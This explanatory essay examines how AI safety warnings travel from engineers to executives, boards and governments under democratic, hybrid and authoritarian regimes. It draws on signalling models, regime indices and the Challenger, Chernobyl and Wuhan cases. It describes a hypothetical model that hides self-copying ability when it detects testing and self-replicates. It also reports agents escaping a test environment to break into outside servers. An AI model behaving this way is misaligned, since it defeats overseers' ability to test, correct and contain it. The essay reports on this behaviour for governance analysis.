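# How AI Safety Concerns Reach Decision-Makers in Democratic, Hybrid and Authoritarian States

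## Who learns of an AI danger, who decides, and how political systems differ

Engineers, testers and academic researchers are usually the first to notice a danger in an artificial intelligence (AI) system, but the people who can delay, change or regulate the system are usually executives, officials and politicians. A safety concern has to get from the first group to the second through a channel, which may be a report to a manager, a disclosure under a whistleblower law, a test result sent to a government institute, advice from an expert committee, an interview with a newspaper or a restricted memo to party leaders. A decision-maker is any person or body that can change how a company builds or releases an AI system, or how the state regulates it, such as a chief executive, board, regulator, minister or party leader. Channels vary between companies. They also vary between countries, because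 a political system affects who dares to speak and who can overrule a company.

### One finding, five stages

In this invented case, an engineer works at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models (some laws define the term by computing power or revenue). The company plans to release a new model in three weeks. Its testers have checked whether the model can copy its own files to an outside server, and the model failed every time. While tracing an unrelated slowdown, the engineer reads the logs of an internal trial in which staff used the same model for ordinary work, and finds that it copied itself without difficulty in four sessions. The engineer removes every sign of testing from the instructions and reruns the test. This time the model usually succeeds, so its earlier failures seem to have depended on cues that it was being tested.

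The first stage is noticing the danger, which in this case took both luck and access to the logs. An outside evaluator (an independent organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims) might have seen only the failed tests.

The engineer must then decide whether to report the result. There are ordinary reasons to keep quiet: the result could be a mistake, colleagues have worked for months towards the release date, and the employment contract contains a confidentiality clause. The engineer also risks retaliation, which is punishment for raising a concern, such as dismissal, lost pay or shares, a lawsuit or prosecution. Defined broadly, a whistleblower is anyone inside an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside it who can act, so the engineer can become one by reporting internally.

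The engineer's manager cannot postpone a release, so the third stage is passing the concern on. The manager forwards twelve pages of results to the head of safety, who gives the chief executive one line in a weekly summary, "possible inconsistency in self-copying tests, under review." Nothing in the line is false, but it leaves out the danger. People in hierarchies have many reasons to soften bad news when they report it to their superiors.

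Suppose the chief executive asks about the line anyway, and the head of training replies that the logs came from a faulty machine. At this fourth stage, the chief executive must decide whether to believe the concern, with two experts who disagree and a launch date to consider. That decision depends largely on whether a third person can rerun the test.

The fifth stage is action. A convinced chief executive can postpone the release, order more training or limit the model to a few customers. A regulator who is just as convinced might have no legal power to do any of this.

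As a rough illustration, if each of the five stages succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, a concern would lead to action about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Making one stage perfect would raise this only to 41%. If one stage succeeded only 5% of the time, the overall chance could not exceed 5%, however reliable the other four were. Real stages are not independent (an engineer who expects disbelief may never report), but the overall chance still cannot exceed that of the weakest stage.

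The engineer could also skip the managers and write directly to a regulator or a journalist. This removes most of the intermediaries, but the warning is harder for an outsider to believe without access to the company's logs. It also usually raises the engineer's risk of retaliation.

### Who knows and who decides

A developer's own staff have the most detailed knowledge because they can see unreleased models, training records and failed experiments. Outside evaluators see what the developer lets them see, often for a short time before release. Academics seldom get this access, but they can study published models, explain why a behaviour arises and judge whether others' evidence is sound.

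The people with the power to act on an AI danger are usually not the ones who discover it. Executives can stop a release within hours. Boards can replace executives but depend on them for most of their information. Regulators can demand documents or impose fines where a statute lets them, and legislators can write such a statute, but this usually takes months or years. In China, the leaders of the Communist Party can redirect the regulators. A few people belong to both groups, such as a chief executive who trained as a machine-learning researcher, but even they rarely read the logs.

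The gap is widest between companies and the state. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by California's governor, found "systemic opacity" across the industry, including in safety practices and testing before release. Its remedies were whistleblower protection for employees, legal protection for outside evaluators, and a system for users and others who see harm after release to report it.

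A concern can reach a decision-maker without changing the decision. It has been heard if the decision-maker replies to it, holds a meeting about it or repeats it in a speech, but it has changed a decision only if the decision-maker does something that would not otherwise have happened. If a chief executive thanks an engineer for a warning and releases the model on the planned day, the company heard the concern but kept to its plan. If the release slips by a month, the cause may be the warning or a shortage of chips. Good evidence that the warning changed the decision therefore requires a record of the earlier plan and something that ties the change to the warning, such as a memo or a participant's account.

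Public statements rarely meet that standard. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected remarks by officials and leading experts in the two countries and found that both sides acknowledged extreme risks from advanced AI. Both governments also signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which mentioned unintended problems of control, so the concern had reached them, at least as far as public statements show. Wasil and Durgin did not cover private discussions, and a warning can change a decision without a public trace, especially in a secretive government.

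### Loss of control and content security

The engineer's finding concerns loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A model is harder to switch off if it copies itself to other machines, and harder to correct if it behaves differently during tests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described a version of this problem to a United States Senate committee in 2023, in testimony that Wasil and Durgin quote. A system whose goal includes or implies preserving its own agency has, in effect, a survival objective. Bengio argued that if designers specify such a system's goal badly and it is powerful enough to exploit a loophole, people may get only a few chances to correct the mistake.

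Content security, a different aim, is the Chinese regulatory goal of keeping politically or socially forbidden material out of AI output. Since the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", a Chinese document on AI *anquan* may cover either subject or both.

A 2024 set of requirements from TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards, does both. In the passages that Wasil and Durgin translate, the committee lists forbidden output, such as incitement to subvert state power, and tells providers to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in one day. It also asks providers to pay attention to long-term risks and to treat with caution any model able to deceive humans, self-replicate or modify itself. Unlike the rule on users' inputs, the passage on deception and self-replication, which fits the engineer's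 finding, sets no threshold or penalty. An employee in China could cite it when raising a concern, but it does not specify what the company must do.

### Democratic, hybrid and authoritarian regimes

In a democratic regime, voters can remove the rulers in fair elections, and the courts, press and opposition can act against the government's wishes. A hybrid regime also holds contested elections, but it tilts them in the rulers' favor and weakens the courts, press or opposition. An authoritarian regime may hold elections too, but voters cannot use them to remove the rulers, who control or tightly limit the courts, press and associations.

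The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg is one of two organisations that publish widely used ratings of political systems. It draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, who assess hundreds of features of each system. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections and related freedoms with checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) also sorts countries into four classes. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough freedom or fairness. An electoral democracy holds them with enough of both, and a liberal democracy also has effective courts, an effective legislature and protection of civil liberties.

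The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) scores countries on democracy from 0 to 10. Experts answer most of its 60 questions, and opinion surveys supply some of the rest. The questions fall into five categories: elections, functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. A country's class depends on the average of its five category scores. Countries above 8 are full democracies, those above 6 are flawed democracies, those above 4 are hybrid regimes, and the rest are authoritarian regimes.

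The latest ratings describe 2025, except for Turkey's EIU score, which comes from the EIU's *Democracy Index 2024* (2025). Seven countries changed class in the EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), but none of them is among the eight below.

| Country | V-Dem class | V-Dem index (rank of 179) | EIU class | EIU score (rank of 167) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | 0.69 (30th) | Full democracy | Above 8 |
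| United States | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | 0.57 (51st) | Flawed democracy | 7.65 (34th) |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | 0.36 (87th) | Flawed democracy | 6.18 (68th) |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 0.26 (105th) | Flawed democracy | 6.96 (47th) |
| Turkey | Electoral autocracy | 0.11 (140th) | Hybrid regime | 4.26 (2024) |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 0.08 (155th) | Authoritarian regime | 3.18 (117th) |
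| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 0.06 (162nd) | Authoritarian regime | 2.03 (148th) |
| China | Closed autocracy | 0.04 (171st) | Authoritarian regime | 2.24 (142nd) |

The indices disagree most sharply over India and Singapore, which the EIU classes as democracies and V-Dem as autocracies. The EIU also ranks India above Singapore, while V-Dem ranks it below. These differences arise partly because the EIU's average includes more than elections. In 2024 it gave Singapore only 5.33 for elections, but scores of 7.14 for functioning of government and 7.50 for political culture helped raise the country's average above the threshold for a democracy. V-Dem's classes depend first on elections and the freedoms around them, so effective government cannot compensate for unfair elections.

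The two also differ on how far democracy in the United States has declined. Nord and colleagues no longer classify the country as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years, after its index score dropped from 0.75 to 0.57 in one year. The EIU recorded a drop of only 0.2 points on its 10-point scale and credited the courts with limiting the damage.

By the definitions above, the United States and the United Kingdom are democratic, Turkey is hybrid, and China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates are authoritarian. Singapore fits the hybrid description best. India's classification is disputed, and an argument that depends on it is weak. In a commentary printed with the work of Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cutoffs between the four classes arbitrary and warn that countries in the same class may be quite different. For instance, India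 and Russia are in the same class, although India's score is about four times as high.

The component scores can be more useful than the regime labels. On V-Dem's measure of courts, legislature, civil liberties and rule of law, Singapore scores 0.77 and the United States 0.75, a difference well within the margin of error. On the electoral index, which includes freedom of expression and the media, the United States scores 0.74 and Singapore 0.43. An engineer who needs a fair court would look at the first measure, and one who plans to call a newspaper would look at the second. V-Dem also rates how far governments give public reasons for their decisions and respect counterarguments, and it scores China 0.23 and Turkey 0.13. The margins of error overlap, so the scores don't show that China is ahead, but they also don't support the idea that contested elections by themselves make rulers readier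 to listen. A measure of public reasoning would also capture little of the confidential advice that Chinese scientists give their leaders.

### What regime type leaves out

Two engineers in the same democracy can have very different chances of getting a safety concern acted on, partly because of who owns their companies. If a founder holds most of the votes, a worried board may be unable to overrule that founder. An engineer at a state-owned developer who complains to the government is complaining partly to the company's owner.

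Secrecy law also restricts disclosure across regime types. A finding about a consumer chatbot may be a trade secret, and disclosing it may bring a lawsuit. If a military customer uses the same model, disclosure may be a crime, including in democracies.

Technical capacity in government matters most when officials are deciding whether to believe a warning. Officials who can rerun the engineer's test can judge the evidence themselves, but those without the staff or computers to do so must decide whom to trust. Holding elections does not give a government this capacity. The EIU lowered its score for the functioning of government in the United States from 6.43 to 5.71 in 2025, the lowest since the index began, and reported that many agencies were struggling after staff cuts. Even the earlier score was below Singapore's for the same year. These scores do not measure expertise in AI, so they are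 only a rough guide to whether a regulator could check a claim about a model.

### Four tests for a channel

Readers can compare channels across countries without relying on regime labels by asking four questions. Who may use the channel? What protects those who use it? Does the receiver have reason to believe them? Can the receiver act?

Only staff can use an internal safety hotline at the engineer's company, and their protection comes from company policy and any applicable employment law. The person who answers can check the claim against the logs, but can delay the release only if the chief executive agrees. Anyone can approach a newspaper, where a source's protection depends on the reporter's discretion and the country's courts. Without documents, the editor has little reason to believe the story. The editor cannot delay a release, although a published article may push a regulator or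 a board to do so. In a country where the government controls the press, the article may never appear, and the engineer may have identified themselves to the authorities by approaching the newspaper.

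## Why warnings get lost on the way up

An organisation's leaders depend on reports from people whose pay, career or safety they control. Subordinates therefore have a reason to leave out whatever might displease their superiors, who then have a reason to doubt what they hear. Political scientists have studied this problem mainly in dictatorships, while economists have studied a more general version in which an adviser knows more than a decision-maker but wants something slightly different.

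### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998) that a dictator can make people applaud but cannot find out whether they mean it. His example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent Nero every available prize, and some of their delegates begged him to sing after dinner. Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. Because Nero's power brought him the prizes, they were useless as evidence of his skill. Wintrobe also argued that the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler knows about their opinions and the more reason the ruler has to feel insecure.

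To examine that argument, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, built a mathematical model. The ruler in the model is popular with probability *p*. A popular ruler always receives public support. An unpopular ruler receives it with probability *q*, because frightened citizens pretend, and *q* rises with repression. After seeing public support, the ruler should put the chance of being popular at

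*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

Suppose a ruler has a 30% chance of being popular. If citizens who dislike the ruler cheer anyway 10% of the time, a cheering crowd raises the estimated chance to 81%. If they do so 90% of the time, it rises only to 32%, so the ruler learns almost nothing from the cheers.

The conclusion about insecurity holds only in some cases, because repression also makes it easier to send out the security forces. In a mildly repressive regime, public support is believable and opponents stay at home. In a very repressive one, the ruler distrusts public support and mobilises the forces anyway, which is wasteful but keeps the ruler in power. The risk of a surprise overthrow lies in between, where a ruler may rely on support that opponents are betting is false. Gehlbach and colleagues give the example of the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu. In December 1989 he addressed a crowd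 assembled by party officials, was visibly shocked when it jeered, and was dead within four days.

The model covers a ruler's popularity, not technical hazards. A ruler who knows little about public opinion can still survive by using force, but security forces cannot repair a faulty reactor or correct a badly trained AI system. Ignorance may therefore be more dangerous to a strong dictator when the threat is technical. The dictator's choice of staff can increase the danger. In a survey of research on dictatorship, Egorov and Sonin (2024) write that dictators almost always end up in an "informational vacuum" among loyal but incompetent subordinates, who may fail to notice a danger as well as fail to report it.

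### Advisers with something at stake

Information can be lost even when nobody is afraid to report it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender who advises a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender reports only which of a few broad ranges the facts fall into, rather than the exact facts.

Suppose, for example, that the danger from a new AI model is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the chief executive wants a level of caution equal to the danger. The head of training knows the true figure but always wants 0.1 less caution than that. If the chief executive took exact figures at face value, the head of training would subtract 0.1 from each of them. The chief executive would expect this and add it back, so the head of training would subtract more, and the chief executive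 would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

The most informative stable arrangement has only two reports, "minor" for dangers below 0.7 and "serious" for those above. The chief executive responds with the average of each range, 0.35 or 0.85. At a danger of exactly 0.7, the head of training wants a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both, and so has no preference between the two reports. The chief executive's estimates are correct on average, but dangers of 0.05 and 0.65 produce the same report, so the chief executive cannot tell a trivial problem from a fairly large one. If the head of training wanted 0.25 less caution instead of 0.1, the reports would carry no information.

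These results assume that advisers face no penalty for what they say and that nobody can check it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes another family of models, in which information is verifiable, so people can withhold it but cannot lie. Silence then becomes suspicious, because an adviser with good news would have shown it. A chief executive can assume the worst about a missing safety test result, but only if they know the test took place. This is a reason to record every safety test before anyone runs it.

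### Several layers, several routes

Most warnings pass through more than one person. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer's warning must go through five layers of management, and each layer passes it on with probability 0.8. The warning then arrives 33% of the time. If the engineer sends it by three independent routes, each with five such layers, all three fail with probability 0.67³, or about 30%, so at least one warning arrives about 70% of the time.

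That gain depends on the routes failing for different reasons. If one official decides what happens to all three reports, they succeed or fail together and the chance stays at 33%. Suppose instead that each route has four separate layers but all three share the fifth, where one person passes on only 20% of warnings. The chance of arrival is then about 16%, and adding more routes could not raise it above 20%. An organisation with a hotline, a safety committee and an inspector can therefore look safer on its organisation chart than it is if all three report to the same person.

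### Cheap warnings and costly warnings

A warning that arrives must still be believed. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a danger is real after a warning, based on how common real dangers are and how often people warn about real and unreal ones. Suppose that 1% of new systems have a serious hidden danger. Where warning is cheap, staff warn about 90% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the safe ones. The chance that a given warning is correct is

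(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%.

Where managers punish warnings, staff speak up about only 50% of the dangerous systems but also about only 1% of the safe ones. Punishment makes warnings rarer and more credible, with about 34% of them now correct. The table applies the same illustrative numbers to 10,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous. Its last column adds a follow-up test that confirms 90% of correct warnings and 5% of mistaken ones.

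| | Cheap warnings | Costly warnings | Cheap warnings, then a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems found (of 100) | 90 | 50 | 81 |
| False alarms (of 9,900) | 990 | 99 | About 50 |
| Chance that a warning is correct | 8% | 34% | 62% |
| Chance of danger if there is no (confirmed) warning | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Testing does better than punishment on every row, though someone has to examine 1,080 warnings. Punishment also makes silence less reassuring, because a system that nobody has complained about is about five times as likely to be dangerous as it would be where people risk little by warning. Punishment makes warnings more credible only if it discourages mistaken ones more than correct ones. Managers who punish people for bad news whether or not it is true may discourage both kinds equally, and then they lose warnings without making the rest more credible.

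### Free media and censorship

A ruler who distrusts official reports can let journalists check them. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), argued that this explains why some dictators tolerate a freer press. Journalists expose officials who perform badly, which gives officials a reason to work, but they also help citizens organise against the ruler. A dictator without oil needs a working economy, and so needs to know which officials are failing. Plentiful oil lets a dictator tolerate bad administration and gives him more to lose in an uprising. The researchers found that media were less free in oil-rich countries, especially undemocratic ones. This fits their theory, although oil could restrict the press in other ways.

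China's censors seem to make a related distinction between criticism and collective action. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected social media posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. Their software downloaded posts before the censors could read them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. They looked for bursts of discussion on 85 topics and matched these to events. Censors removed about 80% of posts during three events connected with protest or unrest, and about 10% of posts on three policy topics, including the one-child policy. In both groups, the rate was similar whether posts criticised the state or supported it. A random sample from all the bursts showed the same pattern.

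Several of the removed posts concerned safety. Censors took down angry posts about children poisoned by lead from battery factories, written after villagers had gathered at one factory to demand answers. They also removed a false rumour that iodine in salt protects against radiation, which had set off a rush to buy salt. But a blogger's post attacking the one-child policy as brutal stayed online.

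Observational studies miss posts that websites block before publication, so the same team ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014). Assistants wrote 1,200 original posts and submitted them to 100 sites between April and July 2013. Each account submitted two posts, one about a protest or similar event and one about an ordinary policy. One post supported the government and the other opposed it. The researchers randomized which post took which position, the order of the posts and the specific events. Writing about the protest-type events raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, while opposing the government had no consistent effect. Automatic filters on 66 of the sites held back at least some posts, and 63% of the posts held back never appeared.

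The researchers also set up their own website in China, closed to the public, and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it. The staff's advice and the software's many options helped explain why other researchers had found different banned words on different sites. Each company chose its own filters, and human censors corrected the results.

Many posts in the 2013 sample, however, coincided with official campaigns asking the public to criticise draft policies, as Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) pointed out in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*. Tolerance of invited criticism is weaker evidence that censors tolerate criticism in general, and Gueorguiev and Malesky favour a more cautious version of the original claim. King and colleagues themselves noted that their method misses self-censorship, arrests and threats. The data are also old, and Lingua Sinica reported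 that the authorities detained or silenced social media users for mild criticism around a military parade in September 2025. Specialists still have some room to disagree about policy, and MERICS's *China's fragile online spaces for debate* describes them doing so in journals, public posts and online communities.

The studies suggest that a Chinese scientist's critical essay about AI is more likely to stay online than a call to protest outside an AI laboratory. They are little guide to what happens to an employee who publishes a company's test results, because employers and prosecutors can punish that person without the censors.

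### Three disasters and their limits as evidence

A reader can follow particular warnings from person to person in the records of the Challenger, Chernobyl and Wuhan disasters, but cannot learn from them how often warnings fail. Investigators look for lost warnings after a catastrophe, but seldom after managers postpone a launch or a doctor's call helps to stop an outbreak. Three disasters also cannot provide a count of the warnings that turned out to be wrong, and hindsight makes the correct ones look clearer than they were. One of the disasters occurred in a democracy and two under communist parties, far too few to show which kind of regime loses more warnings.

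### Challenger, January 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had failed. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the company.

The decision to launch Challenger went through four levels of review. Contractors such as Thiokol certified their parts at Level IV, NASA's project managers reviewed them at Level III, Arnold Aldrich managed the shuttle programme at Level II, and Jesse Moore headed space flight at Level I. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that information about the O-rings had stopped at Level III. Since 1982, NASA had listed the O-rings as parts with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after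 finding damage on an earlier flight, it placed a formal restriction on launches. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the restriction or the waivers.

Two other routes might have carried the same information. A joint group of Thiokol and Marshall engineers was testing the seals, but it did not report to Level II. Each flight review also covered faults found on earlier flights, and that material reached Levels I and II, but it never included the O-rings. The routes were less independent than they looked on paper, because Thiokol and Marshall were close to the source of all this information.

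On the afternoon before the launch, senior managers asked their team to call if any problem arose. About half an hour later, Robert Ebeling, an engineer at Thiokol in Utah, met colleagues to discuss the forecast. They expected a launch temperature of about 26°F (−3°C), far below anything in their data. Ebeling called Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, and McDonald contacted Marshall's office there. At 5:45 p.m. the two organisations held a teleconference. Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy shuttle manager, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay and advised telling Aldrich. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed an answer. Reinartz told the commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

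In a second teleconference that evening, Thiokol recommended in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C). Its head of engineering then reversed the recommendation under pressure from NASA and the company's management, according to the Online Ethics Center. Several engineers still objected. The officials who approved the launch did not know about the first recommendation or the continuing objections. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

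Managers may also filter out a warning because they sincerely think the risk is small, and this stops the warning as effectively as deliberate concealment does. The Presidential Commission found that Thiokol's management and Marshall's project managers did not believe the damage was critical, partly because shuttles had flown safely with eroded seals. But it also found that as the joint problems grew worse, NASA played them down in briefings, which fits the model of an interested adviser better than it fits simple error.

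The warning came out quickly afterwards, when McDonald told the commission about the teleconference. Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the O-rings and that the flight reviews would confirm it, but the commissioners checked the reviews and found no mention of the O-rings.

### Chernobyl, April 1986

At Chernobyl, the warning reached people who could act on it. Reactor 4 exploded on 26 April 1986, during a test of its turbine generator. It was an RBMK, a Soviet design that operators shut down by lowering rods of neutron-absorbing material into the core. Graphite hung below most of the rods. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), when a rod started from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the nuclear reaction there briefly sped up. An emergency shutdown could therefore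 increase the power in part of the reactor before reducing it, and the rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

Engineers measured this effect in December 1983 while commissioning Chernobyl's Reactor 4 and a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, according to Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident*. On 2 February 1984 the Ignalina staff described it in a letter to the authorities in Moscow, the Kurchatov Institute (which supervised the science of the design) and several other plants, including Chernobyl. Forgotten Chernobyl, a website run by enthusiasts, has published a translation of the letter. The chief designer told the plants that modifications would follow, but they had not arrived by 1986. Many specialists apparently thought the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never occur.

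This warning was credible because it came from measurements, and it reached people with the expertise to understand it and the authority to order repairs. But repairs would have interfered with production, and Soviet officials who raised such problems took a risk. The Institution of Chemical Engineers retells an account of a 1986 Kremlin meeting where ministers rebuked a construction chief for challenging the deadline for another nuclear plant. "We lie and teach others to lie," he reportedly muttered afterwards. Reactor 4's managers had bypassed some commissioning tests and started it up before the end of 1983 to meet an energy target.

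Information also failed to travel down to the control room. After an accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975, new rules required operators to shut down an RBMK if the equivalent of fewer than 15 rods remained in the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the fatal test, wrote in *How it was* that staff thought this rule was meant to keep the power evenly distributed. The reactor's documentation did not mention that breaking the rule made the emergency rods dangerous. Operators also could not easily check the number, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes. A Soviet court imprisoned Dyatlov for the accident, so he had reason to blame the design. But the IAEA's advisers confirmed the flaw in the rods and called the poor communication between designers, operators and regulators a critical factor.

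The first official account of the Chernobyl accident left most of this out. In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that an unlikely combination of rule violations by the staff had caused the accident. The IAEA's advisers found this plausible because they had no evidence for judging the rules or the reactor's design. Two later Soviet commissions examined the design more critically. The chairman of one told Nuclear Engineering International that the official who approved the inquiry had warned of serious political consequences and insisted on verified information only. The IAEA published its revised account in 1992, six years after the accident. The Challenger commission took less than five months and was able to question managers in public.

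### Wuhan, December 2019 and January 2020

China had already built a channel for the kind of warning that Wuhan's doctors needed to send. After local and national officials concealed cases during the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003, the government created an online system that let hospitals report infectious diseases to the national disease control centre in Beijing without waiting for local officials to forward the information.

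China's national reporting system did not deliver the first warnings in late December 2019. Zhang Jixian, a doctor at a Wuhan hospital, noticed an unusual pneumonia in several patients and reported it on 27 December. Her hospital informed the district's disease control centre, and other hospitals were finding similar cases. The *New York Times* reported in March 2020 that hospitals had deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the national system because they feared delivering bad news. A hospital could send a report to Beijing in minutes, but its director still answered to officials in Wuhan, so the direct route depended on the same local authority as the ordinary one.

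On 30 December Ai Fen, head of emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a laboratory report that misidentified a patient's infection as SARS. The virus was new but closely related. Ai alerted the hospital and sent a picture of the report to another doctor. The picture soon reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, who warned a private chat group of former classmates. That night the city's health commission told hospitals to report cases to it and not to release information without permission. Its notices leaked online, which is largely how national health officials learned of the outbreak. A team from Beijing arrived the next day.

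Ai later said that the hospital's disciplinary office had severely reprimanded her. On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and two days later they made Li sign a statement admitting to false comments. Doctors who had seen the announcement now knew they could be punished for speaking. The city reported no new infections for more than a week in January, while the city and provincial legislatures held their annual meetings.

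Local officials were not responsible for the whole delay. According to documents obtained by the Associated Press, the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a closed teleconference on 14 January that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS. The public heard nothing comparable until 20 January, when the respiratory specialist Zhong Nanshan confirmed on television that the virus was spreading between people. The government closed off Wuhan on 23 January. Some of the earlier hesitation reflected real uncertainty about how easily the virus spread, but by 14 January national officials were worried enough to prepare the provinces in private.

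Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on state television later that month that a local government could release such information only with authorisation. Li Wenliang died of COVID-19 on 7 February. In March, central investigators found that the police had acted improperly, and the police withdrew the reprimand.

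## Raising a concern inside an AI company

An employee who notices a danger in an AI system usually first tells someone with influence over their job, as Wuhan's doctors did. That person can check the claim against the company's logs, which a journalist can't do, but everyone who handles the concern internally depends on the company for pay or information.

### From the manager to the board

Companies organise this differently, but a concern can typically go to five kinds of receiver.

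| Receiver | What the receiver can usually decide | Where a report can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | To rerun a test, free up staff to investigate or tell superiors | The manager takes the result for a mistake, or softens it to protect a deadline |
| Safety team | To check the evidence and recommend changes or a delay | The executives in charge of the product reject the recommendation |
| Anonymous line | To open an inquiry and choose who conducts it | People without technical knowledge handle it as a personnel complaint |
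| Safety committee | To advise the chief executive or board, and sometimes to delay a release | Executives choose which cases the committee sees |
| Board | To overrule or replace the chief executive | Directors hear only the executives' account |

Two OpenAI employees apparently warned the company's executives in 2026 that it was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives recounted the episode. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Months later, in July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

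The lawmakers took this account from the *New York Times*, so it is third-hand. If it is accurate, the executives answered the warning with a deadline and did not dispute the evidence. OpenAI has since replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours before it happened. This supports the two employees, although the engineers built the monitors after the incident and so knew what they had to catch.

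An anonymous reporting line hides the reporter's name, but the content of a report can still identify them. If only six people could have read the logs of a particular trial, a report about those logs narrows the suspects to six. It also matters who receives the report. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to tell its responsible scaling officer about breaches of the policy, and a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. Without the route to the board, the officer would have handled complaints about their own conduct. The anonymous channel was for breaches of the policy, so it did not cover dangers that Anthropic had not foreseen when writing it.

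Safety committees can have the same conflict of interest. OpenAI (2024) announced that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the committee's four leading members, so he would have been among the people receiving a report that criticised his release plans. He left the committee that September, when OpenAI also gave it the power to delay a release.

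Under an unusual rule, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. The rule is one of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they let the company restructure, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). An employee can cite this rule to a director, but directors can apply it only to problems they hear about.

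It also helps if a director can interpret test results without relying on an executive. In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and its chair said Christiano's technical judgment would strengthen the safety committee's work. Still, a board may be unable to use its formal power. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

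### What companies promise in writing

Several developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company will find and limit catastrophic risks. Staff can more easily challenge a release that breaks this policy than one that merely seems unwise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these documents on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would get 54%.

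The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, which includes audit, board oversight and a risk culture in which staff can speak up. The median governance score was 20%, while a company that adopted its peers' best practices would score 75%. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit, which checks whether a company follows its own rules. Where nobody holds these jobs, concerns must go through the executives responsible for the product.

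Vague promises also make a report easier to dismiss. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. If a company promised only to consider a pause, an engineer whose model has copied itself cannot show that the company broke its promise by continuing development. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for kinds of danger they had not listed in advance.

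These scores rate documents, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ. A company may treat worried staff well without having promised to, or punish them despite promising not to.

### Contracts and shares

A confidentiality agreement protects legitimate company secrets, but a broad one can also forbid staff to reveal a test result that points to a danger. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, so a former employee could breach it by calling the company reckless, even if they quoted only public documents. Some agreements also forbid signers to mention them, so outsiders cannot tell whether former staff who stay silent are satisfied or have signed away the right to complain.

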